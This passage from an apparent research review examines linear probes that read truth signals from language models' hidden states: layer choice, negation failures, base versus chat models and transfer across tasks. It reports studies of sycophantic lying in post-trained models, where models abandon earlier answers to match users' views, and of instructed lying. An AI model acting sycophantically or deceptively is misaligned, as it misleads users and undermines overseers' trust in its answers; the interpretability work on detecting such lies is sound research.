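So a direction that separates true from false statements helps detect sycophantic answers in the base models, but much less in the chat models. The chat models still contain the information, because probes fitted on sycophantic answers detect such answers almost perfectly in the 70B chat model. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the hidden states for sycophantic lying away from those for other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why tuned models are more sycophantic.

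The size of the effect depends on how one fits the probe. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat appeared only with stronger regularisation, which keeps the probe's weights smaller. Even the base models don't treat the two kinds of falsehood alike, since 0.74 is not very high. The labels record whether a model departed from its earlier answer, which may itself have been wrong. However, using only questions with correct original answers gave similar results in the 70B chat model.

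*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points to a possible cause. It compared the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion in a base model and its post-trained version. The base model already had these heads, but the ten strongest early ones had more than twice as much effect after post-training (0.116 against 0.051 on average). Post-training barely changed how the model retrieved answers. A model changed in this way could still have the same stored facts and the same truth direction for plain statements, but the user's opinion would influence its answer more.

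### Why base models are the cleaner test

Post-training adds incentives beyond predicting ordinary text. Developers tune models on example answers that are mostly correct, and human raters tend to prefer answers they believe are true. A truth signal in a tuned model could come from either source, or post-training could have strengthened a weak signal that was already there. The absence of a signal is also hard to interpret, because post-training may have weakened it. If Ying and colleagues had tested only chat models, they might have concluded that training on text produces almost no link between factual falsehood and sycophantic lying.

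Even base models aren't always a clean test of the byproduct view, because developers now often include instructions and worked questions towards the end of pretraining. Ai2 did so in the second stage of OLMo-3. The model still only predicts the next token, but much of this text has correct answers by design. The AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.897 at the end of the first stage are therefore better evidence for the byproduct view than the released models' higher scores, since they show that a fairly strong signal can develop before this material and before any post-training. To show that the model developed the signal because it helps with prediction, researchers would also have to change the training text, as the experiments on small models did.

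Several well-known results come from tuned models. The best-known steering result, inference-time intervention, roughly doubled the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from a baseline of 32.5%. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) lists that baseline as Alpaca's, the same tuned model in which Joshi and colleagues probed for personas. The highest CCS scores of 2022 came from models trained on labelled data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used only tuned Llama and Gemma models, because they are more likely to follow an instruction to judge a statement. This choice makes sense for studying how instructions affect the signal, but it makes the results less informative about where the signal came from.

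The evidence from base models is narrower but still substantial. Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions in base versions of LLaMA-2, and Laubrock's six models were also base models. Most of these successes involve short, plain factual statements.

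## The layers in which truth can be read

Even for short, plain statements, a probe's success depends on which layer it reads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each one produces a different hidden state for the same token. Researchers often look for truth in the middle layers. This works for simple facts in several models, but a probe can sort ordinary sentences almost perfectly at some layer and still mislabel nearly every sentence containing "not" at that layer.

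### Why the middle is a natural place

To represent "Paris is in Japan." as false, a model has to identify Paris as a city, retrieve the country it belongs to and compare that country with Japan. This takes several layers, so a probe on the first layer can detect little about whether the sentence is true. The last layers turn the hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the sentence's truth matters there only if it affects those probabilities.

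If models learn a truth signal because it helps them predict the next statement, attention gives another reason to expect the signal some layers before the last. At each layer, a model processing a token can use earlier tokens only as the previous layer represented them. If a truth signal reaches the full stop at layer 12 of 32, later tokens can use it in the remaining 20 layers, but if it arrives at layer 30, they can use it only in the last two.

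Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a truth signal could persist to the last layer unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. In 14 small models, Vicidomini found that the feed-forward output starts to oppose the truth direction one layer after truth is easiest to read. Removing the part of this output that lay along the truth direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

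In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed one truth direction from statements alone and another from the same statements with context in front, then measured the angle between the two at every layer. In all four models, the directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and much closer together in the middle layers, after which the angle stayed about the same or grew again. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so whatever separates true from false in the early layers apparently has little to do with truth in general. The angle never reached zero, so context changes the direction somewhat even in the middle layers.

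### The first evidence from CCS

In 2022, Burns and colleagues compared layers to check whether CCS merely recovers what a model is about to output. If it did, it should work best on the last layer, which is closest to the output. They ran CCS on every second layer of their six models and found that it worked better in the middle of the network than at the end in T5 and UnifiedQA.

The clearest evidence comes from testing UnifiedQA with the prefix of absurd answers. T5 and UnifiedQA consist of an encoder, which reads the input, followed by a decoder, which writes the answer, so the end of the encoder is the middle of the network. With the prefix, the accuracy of CCS on the decoder fell by 7.5 points, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers, while the accuracy of CCS on the encoder did not fall. Burns and colleagues concluded that intermediate layers are less tied to the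 output than later ones.

This is weaker evidence about depth than it looks, because the two halves also received different inputs. In the encoder test, the question and the candidate answer both went into the encoder, while in the decoder test the question went into the encoder and only the answer went into the decoder. Most current language models have no separate encoder, and the result doesn't show which of their layers would correspond to one.

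### Probes that fail on "not"

Negation is a good test of what a probe has found, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is true but barely changes its wording. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied this test to a kind of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network with several layers rather than a linear classifier. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on true and false statements about five of six subjects, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested them on the sixth.

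Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA-30B, a base model with 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset about capitals. They read layers 52, 56 and 60 because they assumed that a model would evaluate a sentence's truth only after processing its grammar and meaning. They trained ten probes for each case and kept the most accurate. Then they negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

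| Test statements | Layer 52 (%) | Layer 56 (%) | Layer 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after more training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

The rows marked "after more training" show results for new probes that were also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negated statements about the other subject. Even these probes did only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

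The scores below 50% suggest that the probes were responding partly to whether the things in a sentence belong together, regardless of what the sentence claimed about them. A probe that had picked up something irrelevant would score about 50% on negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated sentence the same way as the original, and since it was right on 82% of the originals, it would score about 18%. The actual scores lie between these two, which is why the response to "belonging together" seems to have been only partial.

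### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by proposing that truth takes up two directions in the space of hidden states. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is an average hidden state, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, which works the same way for both polarities, and t_P is the polarity-dependent direction, which reverses for negated statements.

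True and false statements separate along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative, because p is +1, and along t_G − t_P when they are negated. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, and how well it does on negated statements depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer.

Suppose the two vectors are perpendicular, μ is zero and t_G has length 1. The table shows the score that a probe fitted on affirmative sentences gives each kind of sentence. A positive score means "true".

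| Statement | τ | τ × p | Score if t_P has length 2 | Score if t_P has length ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 3 | −0.75 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right whether t_P is longer or shorter than t_G. It gets both negated sentences wrong when t_P is longer and right when t_P is shorter. If the lengths were equal, both negated sentences would score exactly zero. A probe that used only t_G would get all four sentences right regardless of the lengths, but finding t_G requires negated sentences in the training data.

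In the τ × p column, the product is +1 for both sentences that mention Paris and France, and −1 for both that mention Paris and Japan. In sentences like these, the polarity-dependent direction t_P therefore represents whether the city and country match, regardless of "not". The one-layer transformer makes the same comparison when the contributions of France and Paris cancel. The comparison is useful for judging truth, but t_P isn't a truth-tracking representation, because it gives the wrong answer when a sentence is negated.

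Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, including the base version of LLaMA3-8B, so post-training isn't necessary for them. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier that uses both directions was right in 95% of cases where a model had produced a lie or a true answer in a realistic scenario, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. When a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of several features, Bürger agreed that this was possible. t_G had worked on new topics and new kinds of statement, but nobody can test every change in the input.

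Vicidomini found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller base model. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

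Vicidomini then mixed affirmative and negated pairs, without labelling which was which, and looked for the largest source of variation between true and false versions of the same sentence. At layer 15, the resulting direction was almost the same as t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and had little to do with t_G (0.157). This matters for methods like CCS that work partly by finding a prominent feature, because the most prominent such feature in this model was the match between the words, not the truth of the sentence.

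### What changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model, so their formula describes only that layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the analysis at every layer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they ran the same tests on a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models. At each layer, they fitted a new linear probe on 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and tested it on held-out sentences of the same form and on negated ones.

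The probe was nearly perfect on the affirmative sentences from layer 4, but its AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of Bürger's two directions:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
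|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger of the two |

These shares fit the worked example well. Variation grows with the square of length, so a ratio of 0.38 to 0.10 means that t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7. At that ratio, the formula predicts reversed scores on negations. The two are equally long at layer 12, and in later layers the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative sentences will also work on negated ones. Layer 12 is the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in this family of models. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal fact about how models represent truth.

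They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. That can't be quite right if polarity means only whether a sentence contains a negation. Every sentence in the negated test set contains one, so a probe that detected nothing else would give them all similar scores and have an AUROC of about 0.5. The early probes get nearly every pair backwards, so they must be detecting whether the city and the country match. A more natural reading is that the model compares the city with the country within the first few layers and takes the "not" into account over the next ten or so. The model apparently retrieves well-known facts very early, but doesn't finish combining them with what the sentence says about them until the middle of the network.

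For simple facts, the directions that probes found also varied among early layers but were much more alike among later ones. So a high score on affirmative sentences is a poor way to choose a layer. It would have allowed layer 4 to be chosen in the Llama model, and Vicidomini used it to choose layer 14 in the Qwen model, where the direction turned out to be reversed on negations.

This account doesn't explain everything. Layer 14 is halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the reversal lasts into the middle of that model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last eighth of LLaMA-30B, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles negation well at comparable depths. Their probes weren't linear, and their sentences were more varied. LLaMA-30B is also an older model without post-training, so it may never have fully combined the "not" with the fact. But Laubrock's probes sorted negated statements almost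 perfectly in six base models, so a lack of post-training can't be the whole explanation. The most direct test would be to run the sweep on LLaMA-30B, which no one seems to have done.

### Sums and counts

For statements that require calculation, the truth signal appears in later layers. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct equations such as "37 + 15 = 52." and false versions in which the result was off by between 1 and 10. The probe for simple facts was nearly perfect well before layer 12, but at that layer the probe for one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25, it separated correct sums from incorrect ones well. Correct and incorrect equations with two or three operations remained largely mixed together even at layer 25.

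The counting tasks are more informative because they use the same knowledge as the simple facts. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," the signal appeared about as early as for plain facts, but with only two cities, a model can check whether both are in France without really counting. When the list had three cities, the best AUROC fell from about 1 to about 0.8, and longer lists reduced it only slightly further. The signal also appeared much later, at about the same depth as for arithmetic.

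The model could locate the cities in every version, so missing knowledge can't explain the delay. Counting seems to require the extra layers. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty. But length is unlikely to explain most of the delay, because there is a sharp drop between two cities and three, then little change up to five.

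It follows that no single layer is best for everything. Earlier studies often chose the layer where true and false statements differed most compared with the variation within each group. When Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio for each of their tasks, it peaked at different layers. A researcher who chose a layer using city facts could conclude that a model has no truth signal for sums, when the signal is simply a dozen layers further on. (Probes fitted on simple facts also transfer poorly to the harder tasks, even at the same layer.)

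### Which token the probe reads

Each token has its own hidden state at every layer, so researchers must choose which token to probe as well as which layer. They usually probe the end of the sentence, which can mean either the last word or the full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both, found little difference and used the last word, but Vicidomini did find a difference. When a sentence ends in a full stop, its last token is identical in the true and false versions, so a probe on that token at the embedding layer, before the network has computed anything, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any information about truth that a probe finds there at later layers must have come from the earlier tokens through attention.

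Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and a probe can partly succeed by recognising the word. The average AUROC at the embedding layer was 0.534 across six models, when it should have been 0.5. Leaving out the full stop also made truth look simpler than it is, because it shrank a full linear probe's advantage over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes the smaller gap to the answer word, which a single direction can pick out.

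The results of a layer sweep depend on which token the probe reads. If a model compares Paris with France at the word "France" and attention copies the result to the full stop in a later layer, a probe at the full stop can't detect the result before that layer. The three-layer models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained made the comparison at different tokens depending on the random starting point. The layers reported for Llama are therefore those at which truth reaches the final token, and the model may have computed it in a somewhat earlier layer at another token.

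This problem is worse in longer texts. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes fitted on single statements or short conversations generalise very poorly to longer conversations when the lie isn't at the very end. Ending every conversation with the same sentence asking the model to think about the truths and lies in it improved the results considerably. That sentence may help by bringing the relevant information to the last token, but it also prompts the model to assess what it has read, which ordinary text doesn't.

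*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses classifiers that take in the states of a statement's tokens together, rather than relying on the last token. These classifiers can detect a signal wherever it occurs, but they show less about where the model computes it.

### Larger models

In their sweep over layers, Poulis and colleagues tested four post-trained models, each with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They say it is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models, other families or reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. A reasoning model can work through a sum in writing, so it doesn't need to finish the calculation within a single pass through its layers. The truth of a hard statement might therefore become readable only many tokens later, and a sweep over layers can't show whether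 it does.

The evidence from models above 9 billion parameters is thin. Bürger and colleagues found their two directions in LLaMA2-13B, but they analysed only one of its layers, and Levinstein and Herrmann examined only three late layers of LLaMA-30B. Neither study shows at which layer of a larger model the general direction first appears, or over how many layers a probe fitted on affirmative sentences reverses true and false on negated ones.

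The middle layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for a truth signal for simple factual statements in models of up to about 9 billion parameters, provided the probe has passed a test on negations. For sums and counts, the signal appears in later layers, if a linear probe can find it at all.

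## Whether one representation serves different tasks

Even at the best layer, a probe may find one signal for statements about cities and an unrelated one for sums. If tracking truth helps a model predict text in general, one might expect the same signal to separate true statements from false ones on any topic. Some researchers report that probes transfer well between tasks, while others report that the truth directions of different tasks are almost unrelated. They disagree partly because they measure different things and call them all "truth".

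### Two things called truth

In studies of statement truth, the model reads a statement that someone else wrote, and the probe predicts whether the statement is true. These include studies in which researchers supply both a question and a candidate answer, because the model still only reads them. In studies of answer correctness, the model answers a question itself, and the probe predicts whether that answer is right.

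Suppose a model has stored the fact that the capital of Australia is Canberra. When it reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it can compare the statement with the stored fact and detect a mismatch. Now suppose another model has stored Sydney instead and gives that as its answer. The answer matches what the model has stored, so a probe can detect the error only from other signals, such as how uncertain the model was or how obscure the question looked.

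These other cues probably vary a lot between tasks, since what makes a sum hard differs from what makes a name obscure. So if a probe for answer correctness transfers poorly between tasks, that is weak evidence against a shared signal for statement truth. A probe that separates true statements from false ones well on many topics may still be bad at detecting a model's own mistakes.

### Transfer without labels

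Burns and colleagues reported the first encouraging results. These concern statement truth, since the researchers supplied both candidate answers. They fitted CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The tasks had little in common, and even the answer words differed ("Yes" and "No" in some, "Positive" and "Negative" in others). In most cases, a probe fitted on a different task did about as well as one fitted on the test task itself. Probes fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above the 71.2% for probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. The researchers suggest that this is because right and wrong answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks such as judging a review.

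Fitting one probe on all ten datasets at once gave 71.5% accuracy, hardly better than fitting it on a single easy task. If each task had its own direction, a probe fitted on reviews would probably fail on questions about physical common sense.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The paper's main transfer results come from UnifiedQA, T0 and DeBERTa, which all had some training on labelled examples, and that training could have taught them to represent correct answers in a common format. The scoring was also lenient, because Burns and colleagues labelled CCS's two groups as true and false in whichever way gave the higher accuracy on each test set. A probe that separated true from false perfectly on a new task but swapped the two would have counted as a perfect transfer.

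### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark found a clear case of backwards transfer using datasets of true and false statements, which they built to test whether truth has a single representation across topics and sentence forms. The first five rows below contain simple, unambiguous statements, so that a model's ignorance wouldn't confuse the results. The next three contain messier statements from earlier work.

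| Dataset | Example |
|---|---|
| Locations of cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) |
| Comparisons of numbers | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) |
| Negations of the city and translation statements | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) |
| Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | "It is the case both that … and that …" |
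| Companies | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" (true) |
| Common claims | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" (true) |
| CounterFact | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" (true) |
| Likely and unlikely text | Non-factual text with a probable or improbable last token |

To guard against shortcuts, they drew the wrong country for each false city statement with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" were no more likely to be true than others. They also chose the two halves of each "and" statement independently, each with a probability of 1/√2 (about 71%) of being true, so that the whole statement was true half the time.

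The number comparisons show that a signal can match truth within one dataset without representing truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements separated along the same direction but with true and false reversed. This pattern would appear if the most prominent feature were whether the first number is bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements separated in the same order for both kinds of comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the main differences were superficial, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty".

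Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract features, possibly including truth, where smaller ones represent surface features. Their probes support this because they transferred better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted only on number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller" together) classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. This held for logistic regression, the difference of averages and CCS. Knowing whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four doesn't help with the meaning of "silla", so some shared signal seems the natural explanation.

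Adding "smaller than" statements to a probe's training set of "larger than" statements improved its transfer to datasets unlike either. Presumably the mixture stops the probe from relying on features such as "the first number is bigger", which agree with truth in one half of the data and disagree in the other. A probe trained on a narrow dataset can therefore miss a direction that the tasks share, and a failure to transfer may be due more to the training set than to the model.

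These are base models, so the results are more relevant to the byproduct explanation than most of the evidence on transfer. But the results come from one family of models and from statements chosen to be easy.

### Training on many datasets

If narrow training data is the problem, more varied data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this with 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. (A hyperplane is the boundary between "true" and "false" that a linear probe draws, at right angles to its direction.)

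They first showed how badly narrow training can go. They trained probes on TruthfulQA in LLaMA2-7b-chat and tested them on eight other datasets:

| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | Average of eight other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference-of-averages probe | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Tuning the whole model to judge answers | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |

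The third row is perhaps the most useful. Tuning the whole model can draw on anything the model represents about truth, yet the tuned model transferred almost as poorly as the probes did. This suggests that the poor transfer is due to TruthfulQA, which has well-known surface patterns.

Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on 41 datasets and tested it on three kinds of task absent from the training data: completing sentences, answering short factual questions and summarising. Accuracy rose to about 70%, 14 points above that of the earlier single-dataset probe. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the amount of data, and about ten examples per dataset were enough for good results. They take this as support for the "optimistic hypothesis" that a universal boundary may exist.

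The paper describes the boundary as one between a model's correct and incorrect outputs, which would be answer correctness, but the experiments measured statement truth because the researchers supplied the answers. The correct answers came from the datasets, and the wrong ones were other multiple-choice options, answers with altered details, or convincing falsehoods written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some of the transfer could therefore come from the probe distinguishing the datasets' own answers from answers that GPT-4 wrote, since that difference would carry over to any new dataset built the same way.

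Accuracy of 70% is also well below what a universal boundary would suggest, given that guessing scores 50%. Liu and colleagues fitted a preliminary probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picked the one or two heads that worked best on each training dataset, and joined their outputs into one long vector, which the final probe read instead of a single hidden state. A boundary in that space may combine several signals from different places in the network.

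### Harder statements

Truth probes transfer less well to harder statements, even when the topic stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, examines probes for statement truth across the layers of post-trained models. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements also worked on negations and on pairs of city statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country.

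Fitting the probe on a more similar task did not help. A probe fitted on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe fitted on the five-city counts themselves reached 0.82. The hidden states contained a fair amount of information about whether the longer counts were right, but the direction fitted on two cities missed most of it. One likely reason is that a model can check a list of two cities without counting. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may pick up task-specific features that correlate with the labels.

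Probes were similarly limited on sums. A probe fitted on one-step sums did well on new one-step sums but much worse on two-step sums, and a probe fitted on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

In the other direction, from sums to facts, transfer was surprisingly good. The probe fitted on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on the three simple kinds of city statement, including the negated ones. Statements like "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so this result is hard to explain without some signal common to both tasks. The poor transfer to harder tasks may then have two causes. The model may not have worked out whether a hard statement is true, so the statement's representation barely shifts along the shared direction. Where the model has partly worked it out, as with the longer counts, it may store the result elsewhere.

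According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. Truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements, but less well to question-answering collections such as TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. These collections differ from plain statements in subject, clarity and difficulty, so the weaker transfer is hard to attribute to one cause. The counting tasks leave fewer possible causes because they use the same knowledge about the same cities.

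### Asking the model to judge

The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues presented each statement either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". In the early and middle layers, the truth directions under the two conditions had little in common, and for simple facts they were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted on bare statements were also less accurate when tested on the same statements with the question attached. Accuracy fell sharply in particular layers for plain and negated facts, and the gap was consistently large for counts.

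Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, so the difference depends mainly on whether the prompt asks the question at all. Bare statements end in a full stop and the other prompts end in a colon, which could have caused the difference, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth is readable.

Attaching the question also helped some probes transfer between tasks. The probe fitted on one-step sums scored 1.0 on the simple city statements, up from 0.96. The probe fitted on two-step sums, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. A plausible reason is that the model now has to prepare a yes-or-no answer, which it can store in the same way whatever the question is about.

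This makes such results harder to use as evidence for the byproduct explanation. Claims in ordinary text mostly appear without a request to judge them, so what a model represents when it simply reads a statement is closer to what happens in ordinary training. A direction that appears only when the model is about to answer could represent saying "yes" rather than truth.

### Predicting the model's own mistakes

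The findings least favorable to a single representation concern answer correctness. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to detect errors regardless of the task. According to later accounts of their work, probes fitted on one question-answering dataset worked on others that needed a similar skill, such as recalling facts, but failed on datasets that needed a different skill. The team concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

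Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of such failures. They had three post-trained models answer questions from seven datasets, and used a language model to mark the answers right or wrong against the reference answers. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

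Probes transferred well among three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). Probes fitted to biology or mathematics questions did not work on other datasets, and probes fitted to other datasets did not help much with biology or mathematics. The angles between probes followed roughly the same pattern, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

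More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes fitted on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues also tried a more elaborate classifier, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them for each input. It did no better than a linear probe fitted on the same six datasets. With their usual thresholds, linear probes classified an average of 34% of the wrong answers on a new task as correct, and in a fifth of the tests they did so for at least 69%.

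Liu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about varied training data, but they used many more training datasets and a different test. Their model read right and wrong answers that other people or models had written, while Azizian and colleagues looked in Qwen's hidden states for signs that its own answer was wrong. If wrong answers come mostly from missing or mistaken facts, Azizian and colleagues were largely testing whether different tasks share a signal for uncertainty, and the tasks apparently share one only in part.

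Marks and Tegmark's results on statement truth are compatible with these findings, because a model could use one direction for the truth of statements it can check and several for the different kinds of error in its own answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis to reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic results. On this view, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, including some that work on all tasks, some that work on a few related tasks and some that work on only one. A probe fitted on one task would pick up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other tasks would depend on the mixture.

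They built datasets of five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action was wrong |

In the first four datasets, the model reads each statement as if it were its own reply to a request for a fact. The researchers supplied the words, so these datasets measure statement truth. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted on any of the five kinds worked on the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Fiction is one of the five kinds, and "Peter Pan can fly" is false of the actual world, so whatever the probes detect includes agreement with a well-known story.

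Two further datasets involve lying. One is the set of sycophantic answers from the comparison of base and chat models. Its labels record whether the model kept to its earlier answer, not whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. The other, called expectation-inverted, uses supplied statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Its labels are reversed, so a true statement counts as a lie because it departs from what the user asked for.

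Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two datasets. For the expectation-inverted one, it is worth working out what different signals would have scored:

| What the probe detects | AUROC on ordinary statements | AUROC on expectation-inverted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the statement does what the prompt asks | 1 | 1 |
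| Observed | above 0.95 on its own kind | about 0.55 |

A perfect detector of literal truth would have scored 0, not 0.5, because the labels were the reverse of literal truth. The probe's near-chance score of 0.55 could therefore reflect a mixture of literal truth and compliance that roughly cancelled out, or the instruction could have disrupted the signal.

In the reverse test, a probe fitted on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe that tracked only compliance would have scored 1, and one that tracked only literal truth would have scored 0 because its training labels were reversed. The score was nearer 0, so the instruction to pretend apparently left part of the ordinary truth signal in place. The result is better described as a partial success for a signal of literal truth than as a failure of truth probes.

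Finally, Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the datasets. It worked on every dataset, about as well as the best probe for that dataset. They conclude that general truth directions exist, and that fitting a probe on a single dataset does not find them.

However, this probe can't be a detector of literal truth, because it has to score true statements above false ones after an ordinary request and below them after the instruction to pretend. If the hidden state were just the sum of a part for truth and a part for the instruction, the difference between a linear probe's scores for true and false statements would be the same in both cases, so their order could not reverse. (The proof about the one-layer transformer before normalisation uses the same reasoning.) The hidden states must therefore contain something that depends on truth and instruction together. This could be a signal for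 whether the reply fits the request, or two truth signals that operate under different instructions.

### What a small cosine shows

Several of the pessimistic claims rest on cosines, and these can mislead in two ways.

Azizian and colleagues call probes near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, but such probes may still overlap much more than random directions do. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance.

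The second problem is that the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions contain nearly all the variation. A probe's weights in the other dimensions barely affect its scores, but they still affect its cosine with other probes.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the dimensions by how much the test data varies along them. For two probes with weights w and v, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, the covariance-weighted (or Mahalanobis) cosine is

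weighted cosine = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Suppose a hidden state has three uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and another has (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 1/10, so they look almost perpendicular. Their weighted cosine is 1/1.09, or 0.92, because the first dimension accounts for most of the variance in both probes' outputs.

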